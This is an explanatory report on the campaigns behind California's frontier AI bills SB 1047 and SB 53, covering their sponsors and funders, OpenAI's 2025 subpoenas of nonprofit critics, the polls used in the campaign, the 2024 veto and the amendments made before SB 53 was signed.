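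Their strongest reply would have been to point to Tallinn's other grants. In 2025 his fund recommended $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, more than it recommended for Encode. Tallinn's giving seems to depend much more on concern about AI than on party. Omidyar's giving is harder to defend as politically neutral, but a Republican legislator can judge a bill on safety plans by reading it, regardless of who funded the people who suggested it.

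### Why OpenAI subpoenaed its critics

OpenAI had a different suspicion, that its competitors were paying. In 2025 it used a lawsuit to try to find out.

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit and now runs a rival AI company. He sued to stop OpenAI from restructuring as a more conventional for-profit company. Encode filed an amicus brief, in which an outsider offers arguments to the court. Goldman reported that the brief supported some of Musk's arguments. Musk had also bid for OpenAI in February 2025 and had reportedly tried to bring Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, into the bid. OpenAI's lawyers wanted to know whether the nonprofits opposing the restructuring were working with Musk or Zuckerberg.

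Each side in a lawsuit can use subpoenas to demand documents from third parties. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits said they had received one: Encode, The Midas Project, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and Ekō.

The demands on Encode are the best known because OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, published them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, reproduced all nine. OpenAI asked for:

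- documents about any role Musk had in founding Encode, and about any gift from him;
- documents about any coordination with Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute concerning OpenAI or the lawsuit, and any messages exchanged with them;
- the name of every funder, with the amount and date of each gift;
- everything Encode had about OpenAI's governance and structure;
- everything it had about SB 53 or the bill's possible effect on OpenAI;
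- documents about any involvement by Musk in an open letter to OpenAI about the restructuring;
- everything it had about Musk's bid or any other attempt to buy OpenAI.

Mowshowitz thought the request about Musk's gifts was reasonable and most of the others were far too broad. He isn't neutral, since he was one of the three evaluators on the panel that recommended nearly all of Encode's 2025 grant from Tallinn. But the wording of the demands is public, so readers can check his assessment.

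The request about SB 53 caused the most anger. The California Legislature was still considering the bill when a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin with the subpoena in August 2025. Calvin said it would have covered private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He waited to publish his account of this request until 10 October, after the governor had signed the bill, because he didn't want the story to become a fight between Encode and OpenAI.

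Tyler Johnston, the only employee of The Midas Project, received two 15-page subpoenas from OpenAI, one for himself and one for the organisation. They demanded all its funding sources and its documents about OpenAI's structure. Johnston told Field that the group had raised less than $75,000 the year before, so if Musk was funding it, he would have had to be "very thrifty about it". In its subpoena to Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, OpenAI reportedly asked about SB 1047 and about AB 501, a California bill that might have blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI also subpoenaed the San Francisco Foundation, which had told the company in a meeting months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

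Some of the evidence of a connection to Musk was very weak. OpenAI suspected the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity partly because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, the owners were an elderly couple who had named the company after the street's old name.

### OpenAI's explanation

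Kwon said that Encode had put itself into the lawsuit by filing a brief, that it hadn't fully disclosed its funding, and that subpoenas are a routine way to check. He said the same suspicion applied to the other groups, which had campaigned against the restructuring after Musk sued. On SB 53, he said that lawyers normally begin by asking for "all" documents and then negotiate, and that OpenAI had never opposed the bill. He also denied that the visit was a surprise, saying the deputy had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

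Some of this is fair. Encode did choose to take part in the case, and it still doesn't publish how much each donor gives. Johnston's subpoena didn't mention SB 53, so OpenAI wasn't asking every critic about the bill. But the custom of asking for too much doesn't explain why the subpoena covered a California bill at all. If OpenAI only wanted to know whether Musk was behind Encode's work on SB 53, it could have asked for documents about Musk and SB 53. Instead, it asked for everything about the bill and listed Musk's involvement as one example.

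James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how the groups' funding mattered to the lawsuit, and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay their legal fees. In August, a judge who had earlier let OpenAI look into Musk's takeover plans said that the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to obtain. Even Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on keeping to its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

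### Was a rival paying?

Calvin said that Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to anyone there, and OpenAI has produced no evidence that he did. The nearest connection is indirect, through the Future of Life Institute, which funds Encode and received $10 million from Musk in 2015. This may be why OpenAI's lawyers named the institute alongside Musk and Meta, but a gift made ten years earlier to one of Encode's several donors is very weak evidence that Musk was directing anything.

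The Decoder quoted OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary asking whether the groups' backers held shares in OpenAI's competitors. At least one backer had bought some. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part in it. Encode's funding rule allows it to accept Tallinn's money because he is an investor, not an executive.

Tallinn's investment in Anthropic doesn't show that the campaign for SB 53 was a commercial attack on OpenAI, though legislators have good reason to want to know about it. An investor in Anthropic could profit from laws that burden OpenAI more than Anthropic, but the state laws put the same duties on both companies. Profit also seems an unlikely motive for Tallinn, who was paying for research on AI risk years before Anthropic existed.

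### How the subpoenas ended

Encode sent OpenAI a formal objection and handed over no documents, and Calvin told Goldman that OpenAI never replied. Kwon gave a slightly different account, saying that the two sides' lawyers had civil exchanges in which Encode's lawyer denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest. He added that the period for collecting evidence had closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered.

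The nonprofits bore a heavier burden than OpenAI did, relative to their size. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought had saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Lawyers told Johnston that he didn't have to produce everything OpenAI had asked for. When he then tried to buy insurance against future legal costs, every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

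## How did three groups get SB 1047 to the governor, and why was it vetoed?

Senator Scott Wiener and three nonprofit sponsors got SB 1047 through both houses of the California Legislature in August 2024 with large majorities. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, although the campaign had won the support of unions, Hollywood actors, two of the world's most famous AI researchers and, in most polls, voters.

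### How Wiener came to the subject

Wiener represents San Francisco, where many people talk about the dangers of AI at parties. In 2023 he went to a series of "A.I. salons" with researchers, entrepreneurs and activists, according to a New York Times report quoted by the blog Astral Codex Ten. The blogger adds that an ex-girlfriend once explained AI risk to a state senator, after working out her explanation on the drive there. The rest of the blog's account comes from anonymous supporters of SB 1047, so it gives only one side's view.

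Senator Scott Wiener began with an outline, SB 294. According to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, the bill would have required AI companies to test their most advanced models and tell the state how they planned to respond to any risks, and would have made them liable for foreseeable damage. Wiener then looked for organisations to help turn the outline into a full bill. Nathan Calvin, then at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2024 that this was how Wiener got in touch with the three sponsors.

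Senator Wiener seems to have approached the groups first. Calvin told Pirate Wires (2024), a technology publication critical of the bill, that the Center for AI Safety set up its lobbying arm, the Action Fund, "partially" because the senator had contacted it.

### Who wrote the bill

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who opposed SB 1047, argued that the Center for AI Safety and its director, Dan Hendrycks, drafted it "in all but name". His article *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* calls Hendrycks the bill's intellectual driving force and says effective altruists had influenced Wiener for years. Part of the evidence is a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy to California YIMBY, a group that sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills. The grant may explain how Wiener knew some of these people, but it's weak evidence about why he took up AI.

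Calvin said that the three sponsors added technical detail to Wiener's general intentions, and that Wiener was "very deeply in the details" himself. Ball and Calvin mostly agree about where the technical content came from but disagree about who was in charge, which outsiders can't settle without seeing the drafts. Sneha Revanur of Encode said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that the sponsors were in the room for many of the negotiations, but that the decisions largely depended on Wiener.

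Among the sponsors, the Action Fund contributed technical expertise and Hendrycks's contacts, including Elon Musk, and paid for the first statewide poll. Economic Security California Action wanted CalCompute, the public computing cluster. Astral Codex Ten describes the result as some kind of deal that put two wish lists into one bill. SB 1047 included CalCompute from the day Wiener introduced it.

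Encode recruited allies for the bill, and Revanur recalls "wrangling labour unions and Hollywood actors" and coordinating letters of support. Ball credited the group with bringing in more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, but complained that some of them didn't believe in catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. Broad coalitions do include people with different motives, and legislators probably cared more about the union's support than the reasons behind it.

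### What the bill required

In its final form, SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. No existing model was that expensive when the Legislature voted. The bill also covered versions of these models that someone else had spent at least $10 million modifying.

A developer would have had to write a safety and security plan explaining how it would:

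- protect the model from theft;
- shut down every copy under its own control in an emergency;
- test whether the model could cause "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage;
- build in safeguards against dangerous uses.

The bill also required the developer to publish its test results and undergo an annual audit. If the developer broke the rules and its model caused critical harm, the attorney general could sue. The bill protected employees from retaliation for reporting violations.

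Calvin called the bill modest, because most of these duties resembled voluntary promises AI companies had already made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. But the bill would have been legally binding, whereas a company can drop a voluntary promise when a competitor gets ahead. The penalties were also much larger than those in today's state laws. In the June version, the maximum fine for a first violation was 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, or $10 million for a $100 million model. California's current maximum is $1 million.

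### The amendments

The bill changed greatly between its first hearings and the final vote. The first two columns below come from the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024).

| | March 2024 | June 2024 | Late August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million |
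| Standard of safety | Certify that the model lacks hazardous capabilities, or adopt safeguards | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Audits | "As appropriate" | By an accredited outside auditor from 2028 | Annual |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | The division, under a five-member board | A board, but no division |
| Fines | Possible before any harm | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |

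The Assembly committee made the bill stricter in some ways, adding the outside audits and removing an exemption that would have spared some developers most of the duties. The committee's chair was Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who is now AB 1's author. Her staff told members in the official analysis that the requirements were "not onerous" and that basic risk assessments were the "bare minimum" Californians should expect.

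The August amendments mostly weakened SB 1047, and Anthropic had asked for several of them. The company was formally neutral but offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it. It doubted that California could find the money and technical staff for a new regulator, and it wanted companies to be liable only after a catastrophe, so that they could choose their own precautions. Calvin said Anthropic got "a good fraction" of what it wanted. He also pointed to the state's large budget deficit, which gave the Appropriations Committee a separate reason to avoid paying for a new agency. Wiener dropped the threat of perjury charges too, which critics had used to claim that startup founders might go to prison. The charge would have applied only to intentional lies, and the bill didn't cover small startups.

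The Senate had passed an earlier version 32–1. The Assembly passed the amended bill 49–15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, and the Senate then approved it 29–9. Opposition in the Senate therefore grew from one vote to nine as the bill got weaker. Calvin had noticed that the concessions also seemed to make opponents outside the Legislature louder. LeBov and Micheli warn lobbyists that opening with a demanding bill carries this risk.

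SB 1047 passed by large majorities, but not large enough to override a veto. An override takes two-thirds of each house, which is 54 votes in the Assembly, where the bill had received 49.

### Polling as a campaign tool

The sponsors paid for polls and used them to argue that voters overwhelmingly supported the bill, while their opponents had a poll of their own. Support ranged from 28% to 78% across the polls, mostly because the pollsters described the bill so differently.

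| Fieldwork in 2024 | Poll | Respondents | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–22 May | David Binder Research, for the Action Fund | 800 likely California voters | 77% | Not reported |
| 4–5 August | AIPI | 1,000 California voters | 65% | 25% |
| 9–12 August | Rosenblatt, promoted by the California Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% | 46% |
| 11–13 September | YouGov, for Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | 78% | 12% |
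| 13–14 September | AIPI, with Dean Ball | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% | 25% |

The 77% figure comes from David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The pollster told people that companies building the most powerful AI would have to test it before release and add "reasonable safeguards" if it could, for example, shut down the power grid or help create biological weapons, and that the attorney general could hold them accountable if they didn't. This description is accurate, but few people are likely to oppose reasonable safeguards against biological weapons. It also leaves out everything a voter might dislike, such as the new state agency that was then in the bill, and gives no argument against the bill.

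YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) used nearly the same wording four months later, so its similar result isn't much of an independent check. The sponsors' 80% figure comes from a second question, which asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill and didn't offer "not sure" as an answer. The previous question did offer that option, and 10% chose it while 78% supported the bill. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) therefore slightly overstates support in its title. A bigger problem is that most respondents didn't live in California, so they couldn't vote for or against Newsom as governor.

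The Chamber of Commerce's poll was much worse. In *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. They then read that SB 1047 would make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave the state. The startup claim was misleading, since the bill only covered models costing over $100 million. The Chamber's spokeswoman told The American Prospect that the question came directly from the bill's language. Wiener called it the most manipulative poll question he had ever seen. Even so, fewer than half of respondents opposed the bill.

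The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours regulation, ran several polls of its own and usually gave respondents arguments from both sides. In July it found 59% in favour of the bill and 20% against (*California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*). After critics attacked its earlier questions, AIPI wrote a new set with Ball, a committed opponent of the bill. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports 62% in favour and 25% against. This is the best estimate available, because an opponent helped word the questions. Support was 15 points below the figure the sponsors liked to quote, but it was still a large majority and included 53% of Republicans.

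Wording also changed whether voters seemed to favor federal or state AI policy. Rosenblatt asked where AI policy was "best addressed" and found that 51% preferred the federal level and 25% preferred the state level. AIPI and Ball asked whether California should take the lead if Congress did nothing, and 47% said yes, while 34% wanted only federal rules. Many people probably had no settled opinion and were reacting to what they had just read.

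The supporters also used polls to resist amendments. In August, AIPI's *Poll* reported that Californians rejected Anthropic's proposals, with 69% wanting the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred and 56% wanting to keep the Frontier Model Division. Wiener conceded both points within weeks. He apparently thought that making the bill cheaper and Anthropic friendlier to it mattered more than the poll results.

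After the veto, the three sponsors and Wiener issued a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Its list of coalition members includes the California Legislature, "77% of California voters" and employees of AI companies. The 77% figure comes from a May poll, and people who answer a poll haven't necessarily joined a campaign. The statement also reports that just over 4,000 people phoned the governor's office in September, which is probably a better measure of how many cared enough to act.

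### Hendrycks and Gray Swan

In July 2024, Pirate Wires reported that Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company selling AI safety tools that seemed well suited to producing the data auditors would need under SB 1047. The company had launched that week, about a month after the Assembly committee added mandatory outside audits to the bill. Hendrycks could therefore have profited from a bill that his own organisation had helped write.

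Gray Swan (2024) replied six days later that it took no position on the bill, was not an auditing company and would never become one. Hendrycks would give up his entire stake to avoid "even the appearance" of a conflict, and would stay on as an unpaid adviser. Astral Codex Ten values the stake at about $20 million but cites no source.

The charge was reasonable when Pirate Wires made it. Gray Swan could have benefited without doing audits, because developers facing new safety duties would presumably buy more safety products. But nobody has shown that Hendrycks asked for the audits to help the company, and giving up a stake that might be worth millions is strong evidence that money wasn't his main motive. He should still have sold the stake, or at least disclosed it prominently, before the bill's opponents found it.

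Hendrycks was also a safety adviser to xAI, Musk's AI company, though this connection received less attention. The bill would probably have regulated xAI, but Hendrycks still didn't oppose regulation, and his role there ended up helping the campaign.

### Who opposed the bill, and why

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, as did TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was the loudest opponent. The firm hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist whose birthday dinner had got Newsom into trouble during the pandemic, according to The American Prospect. The startup accelerator Y Combinator hired its first California lobbyist, who also had close ties to the governor. Its chief executive, Garry Tan, dismissed a list of the bill's supporters as "EA just doing EA things", referring to effective altruism, Fortune (2024) reported.

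The strongest argument against the bill was about open models, which anyone can download and modify. Ball argued that developers would stop releasing these models if they might be liable for crimes strangers committed using them. The shutdown rule covered only copies the developer controlled, so some critics, including the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, were wrong to claim that it would apply to open models. But Ball's point about liability didn't depend on that claim. A developer can't withdraw a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, and the bill would have made releasing one riskier. Supporters would reply that developers ought to be careful precisely because they can't withdraw the model.

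Others thought California was the wrong place to regulate AI. On 15 August, eight Democratic members of Congress from the state urged Newsom to veto the bill. Representative Zoe Lofgren organised their letter, and Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna also signed. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, publicly opposed the bill the next day. Wiener agreed that one federal law would be better, but told KQED that Congress had "not even come close" to passing one.

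The American Prospect calculated that Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna had together received more than $2.7 million over their careers from leading AI companies, AI investors and their employees. All three represented parts of Silicon Valley, so they would have had wealthy technology donors whatever they thought of SB 1047. The donations show whom they were used to listening to, but not that the money bought their opposition.

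Calvin suspected that many opponents cared less about SB 1047 than about the bills that might come after it. He thought they expected, correctly, that other states would follow if California regulated models, so they wanted to stop the first law. This would explain why the amendments did so little to calm them.

Anthropic wrote after the amendments that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but stopped just short of endorsing it. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed it outright on 26 August, days after he and Hendrycks had talked about it, although he had viciously insulted Wiener on social media the month before. Their positions made it harder to argue that no serious AI company could live with the bill. It was also harder to argue that the largest companies had designed it to crush small competitors, because OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

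### Why Newsom vetoed it

Explaining his veto on 29 September, Newsom objected that SB 1047 regulated models by their size and cost. He said this could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models could turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

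Wiener complained that Newsom thought the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Astral Codex Ten criticized Newsom more harshly, arguing that nobody in the debate had wanted stricter rules for small models and that he had no plan to write any.

The objection about size has held up better than its critics expected, since SB 1047's definition would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. But it probably wasn't why Newsom vetoed the bill, because a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same number as its size threshold. SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. It seems Newsom could accept a law about large models but disliked how much SB 1047 demanded of the companies building them.

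The bill's supporters blamed the veto on Governor Newsom's friends and donors. Astral Codex Ten names the investors Ron Conway, Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan as likely influences. Conway had given $200,000 to Newsom's successful campaign against a recall election in 2021 and had helped organise the technology industry behind him. Their influence is plausible, and the bill's opponents clearly chose lobbyists whom the governor knew. But the account comes from anonymous sources on the losing side, and nobody has produced evidence of what any of the three investors said to him. Newsom also had ordinary political reasons to hesitate, because the industry is a huge part of California's economy and senior members of his own party had made a veto easier to defend.

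Wiener complained about the timing of Newsom's objections, which he said he would have welcomed while there was still time to change the bill. He and the sponsors had spent the summer negotiating with Anthropic, but they either couldn't find out what Newsom would accept or guessed wrong.

### Did SB 1047 have to fail for SB 53 to succeed?

Qureshi used almost exactly those words as a heading in a summary of the 2026 interview with Revanur. Revanur herself said only that "you could even make the argument" that the groups needed SB 1047 to pass SB 53 in the form it took.

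The campaign for SB 1047 helped SB 53. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors also sponsored the later bill, and Wiener's office already knew them. Legislators had spent months hearing about frontier models. Revanur also says the fight got the attention of Newsom, who said SB 1047 had created its own weather system.

The veto itself helped in a narrower way, by leading Newsom to convene an expert working group. Wiener built SB 53 around the group's recommendations, which made the bill much harder for Newsom to reject. But the veto was necessary only for getting this weaker law. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, California would have had a stricter law a year earlier and wouldn't have needed SB 53.

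The veto may not have been necessary to get a law like SB 53. If Newsom's office had told Wiener in the summer of 2024 what it could accept, he might have cut the bill down to something similar and got it signed that September. Revanur concedes that the mood had also changed by 2025, because new reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 had made people in Sacramento more anxious about AI. New York enacted its own frontier law three months after California without an earlier veto, although its supporters had California's example to follow.

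## What did the sponsors give up to get SB 53 signed?

In the last weeks before the final votes in September 2025, the sponsors of SB 53 lost annual audits, whistleblower protection for contractors, most of the duty to report stolen models, and public reports on the risks of models that companies use only internally. The audits had been in the bill only since July, so comparing the law with its strongest draft overstates what the sponsors gave up.

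### A new third sponsor

Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund sponsored SB 1047. In 2025 the first two sponsored SB 53 with the Secure AI Project. The Action Fund was no longer a sponsor, and none of the official bill analyses explains why. It is also missing from the 48 supporters listed by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), although the list includes a university lab and several small companies.

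Calvin and Beckstead had left the Action Fund and its parent charity for the other two groups, which may be the whole explanation. The charity's ideas remained part of the debate, since Assembly staff quoted a textbook by Hendrycks when explaining the dangers of AI to legislators.

### Waiting for the governor's experts

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). By late March it had only two parts, CalCompute and whistleblower protections. The protections applied at companies that had used computing worth at least $100 million to train a model, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). The Senate passed this two-part version 37–0 in May.

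Starting with a modest bill worked well for SB 53. SB 1047 had begun as a demanding bill, and its opponents stayed hostile however much Wiener amended it. SB 53 passed the Senate before it contained much that the industry disliked, and the Senate then only had to vote on whether to accept the Assembly's changes. Wiener may have planned to start small, or he may have been waiting for the governor's experts to finish their report.

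Newsom had set up the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models after he vetoed SB 1047. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Li had publicly criticised SB 1047, so opponents of regulation couldn't easily dismiss the group as supporters of the bill.

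The group published its final report in June 2025. Long extracts appear in an analysis for a July hearing by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The report argues that AI developers know much more about the dangers of their models than anyone else does, and compares this with the tobacco companies that hid what they knew about lung cancer. It recommends that:

- developers publish their risk assessments and how they deal with the risks;
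- developers report dangerous incidents to the government, and users be able to report them too;
- lawmakers consider protecting employees who report dangerous practices that don't break any law;
- outside experts assess the models, because developers don't fully understand the risks themselves.

Some of the report was awkward for the sponsors. It described computing power as a doubtful measure of danger and suggested using it, if at all, as a first filter. It also warned against using company size to decide which companies to cover, since small companies can build dangerous models. SB 53 ended up relying on both computing power and revenue.

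### The July expansion

On 9 July, Wiener announced amendments that made SB 53 mainly a transparency bill, adding requirements for safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting. In a press release that day, Encode AI (2025) described these requirements as promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily.

The Secure AI Project and its allies made a different argument in their letter to the Assembly committee, matching four recommendations from the working group's report to parts of the bill. This was a clever way to lobby the governor, who had complained that SB 1047 wasn't based on evidence and had chosen the working group's experts himself. The groups acknowledged that the report hadn't endorsed any particular bill.

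A week later the committee made the bill tougher, with Wiener's agreement. It lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50, after its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told Wiener that 100 "seems like a lot". Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, later said of the threshold that "we had to pick a number". The committee also added annual independent audits from 2030 and set the fines, which the draft had left blank.

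Staff defended the audits by saying that a teacher wouldn't let students grade their own exams. They set the start date at 2030 because there weren't yet enough qualified AI auditors. Neither the sponsors' letter nor Encode's press release had asked for audits. The sponsors presumably welcomed them, but when the audits were dropped in September, the sponsors lost a provision that the committee had added for them.

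The committee amended the bill to exempt any developer with annual revenue of $100 million or less. Anthropic had suggested a similar threshold earlier that month.

### What changed by September

The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides in private which bills reach the full Assembly. It came out on 29 August with weaker provisions, and more amendments on 5 September weakened it further, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill again on 11 September, and its new analysis (2025) lists the provisions that had been removed. The table compares the September version with the one the committee approved in July.

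| | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Highest fine | $10 million, for repeated, knowing and dangerous violations | $1 million for any violation |
| Revenue threshold for most duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, plus contractors, advisers and board members who work on catastrophic risk | Employees in safety roles |
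| Theft of a model | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Model reaches a danger threshold set by its developer | Reportable the first time | Not reportable |
| Risks of models used internally | Assessments published online | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| Cyberattacks that count as catastrophic | Those a model carries out or assists | Those a model carries out without human supervision |
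| Changes to which companies are covered | Attorney general decides | Department of Technology advises the Legislature |
| Local rules on catastrophic AI risk | Not affected | Overridden if adopted since 1 January 2025 |

The cut in the highest fine, from $10 million to $1 million, matters less than it seems. In the July version, the $10 million maximum applied only when a company knowingly broke the law in a dangerous way for at least the second time. The first time, the maximum was $1 million. For an accidental violation that endangered nobody, it was $10,000, and a company had 30 days to correct its first one without a fine. The September version drops the 30 days and allows up to $1 million for any violation, depending on its severity. This is easier on the worst repeat offenders but could be much harsher on companies that make smaller mistakes. Trade groups complained that a company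 could now owe $1 million for "a possible paperwork error".

The change to the attorney general's powers may prove a bigger loss. Under the July version, the attorney general could have updated the definition of a covered developer every year, as long as it applied only to well-resourced companies at the frontier. Under the final law, the Legislature has to pass another bill to change the definition. This is a serious weakness because companies can now build leading models with less computing power than the law's threshold. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both the computing and revenue thresholds, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, though others may have met them without announcing it.

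The new wording on cyberattacks also leaves a large gap. LawAI points out that if a person directs an attack, it doesn't count as a catastrophic risk, however much damage it does. Yet the working group had named AI-enabled hacking among the dangers for which evidence was growing.

The sponsors probably gave up very little by accepting the rule against local laws, since few cities were likely to regulate frontier models. It was still an odd concession for Encode, which had boasted in its July press release of helping to stop Congress from overriding state AI laws and was now sponsoring a bill that let the state override city laws.

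Some of the September changes made the bill stronger. It now explicitly required large developers to "comply with" their safety frameworks, as well as write and implement them. Developers below the revenue threshold, which had been exempt in July, now had to report incidents and publish basic information about new models. Both rules are in the signed law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

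### Who asked for the cuts?

Mebust said the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Nobody involved has publicly explained who asked for which change. When San Francisco Public Press investigated, Wiener said he couldn't recall the details, and a spokesperson declined to name the people or organisations involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener's office, which state law allowed but didn't require it to withhold.

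The newspaper also got no answer from Wiener's legislative director, Severiano Christian, who is apparently the same person as Seve Christian, now Encode's director of California policy. If so, someone at Encode probably knows exactly how the final text came about.

The trade groups' letters provide the best clues. In July the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected to:

- the attorney general's power to redefine which companies the bill covered;
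- the inclusion of contractors in the whistleblower rules;
- the requirement to describe safety measures "in specific detail";
- the lack of an exception for false statements that a company hadn't made intentionally.

By September, Wiener had changed all four. The same letter suggested excluding several kinds of risk from the bill, including those involving publicly available data, federal operations and harm to which a model hadn't materially contributed. The final definition of catastrophic risk has three exceptions that closely match these suggestions. The governor's office or an AI company may have asked for the same changes, but the trade groups got much of what they wanted.

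The Chamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" but remained opposed unless he amended the bill again. They wanted 60 days to correct violations, more flexible deadlines for reporting incidents, and a clear statement that developers weren't responsible for models that unrelated companies had substantially modified.

They also complained that SB 53 left out small developers, which could build dangerous models too. The working group had said much the same, so the complaint was fair, but it was strange coming from the Chamber, which a year earlier had promoted a poll in which voters were warned about the cost of SB 1047 to small startups. The trade groups' members include large technology companies, which would naturally prefer rules that also apply to their smaller competitors.

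Sunny Gandhi of Encode gave the clearest account of why a sponsor might accept the cuts. He told San Francisco Public Press that companies were worried about bad publicity and the loss of trade secrets, and that a very large number of people could abuse the whistleblower protections if the bill covered too many people. The sponsors wanted to protect the public, he said, "but we also take seriously the concerns of a lot of the frontier labs". Gandhi seems to have thought some of the companies' objections were right, so the sponsors may not have regarded every cut as a loss.

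### What the AI companies said

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, after stopping just short of endorsing SB 1047. Mebust said the company had also given Wiener's office "technical assistance" with the bill. In its letter to legislators, Anthropic said it would prefer a federal law but that AI would keep advancing while Congress tried to agree on one. It already published a safety framework and detailed reports on its models, so SB 53 would require little new work from it. It argued that without a law, competition might lead companies to cut back on their voluntary safety measures.

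Anthropic's point about voluntary measures is one of the best arguments for the bill, even though Anthropic benefits if its competitors have to do what it already does. Under SB 53, a company can weaken its framework, but it has to publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days.

OpenAI didn't formally oppose the bill, though it subpoenaed Calvin during the negotiations. In a letter to Newsom, it asked California to treat companies as complying with state rules if they followed federal or international ones. The final law lets the state accept equivalent federal rules for reporting incidents, but not international ones. Google took no public position, and Meta started a super PAC to fight AI regulation.

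The Assembly passed SB 53 by 57 votes to 7 on 12 September, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

### Did the cuts hollow out the law?

Some early supporters were unhappy with the result. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which helps whistleblowers, told San Francisco Public Press that the narrower protections were concerning. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said SB 53 would be "nowhere near good enough" if it were the only AI safety law California ever signed.

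Both organisations were still on the committee's list of supporters on 11 September. The committee warned in its analysis that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, since the new text had come out only the week before. The list therefore doesn't show that every group on it approved of the final bill. It also overstates the number of supporters, because Encode appears three times under different names.

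Critics are right to object that SB 53's whistleblower protections leave out contractors. AI companies often hire outsiders to test models for dangerous abilities, so contractors are some of the people most likely to discover a problem. The threshold for reporting a risk is also very high, since an employee may have to judge whether a danger could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Someone who expects 40 casualties could lose their job for speaking up, unless another law protects them. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) points out that the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal finance law, protects whistleblowers without requiring a minimum amount of damage.

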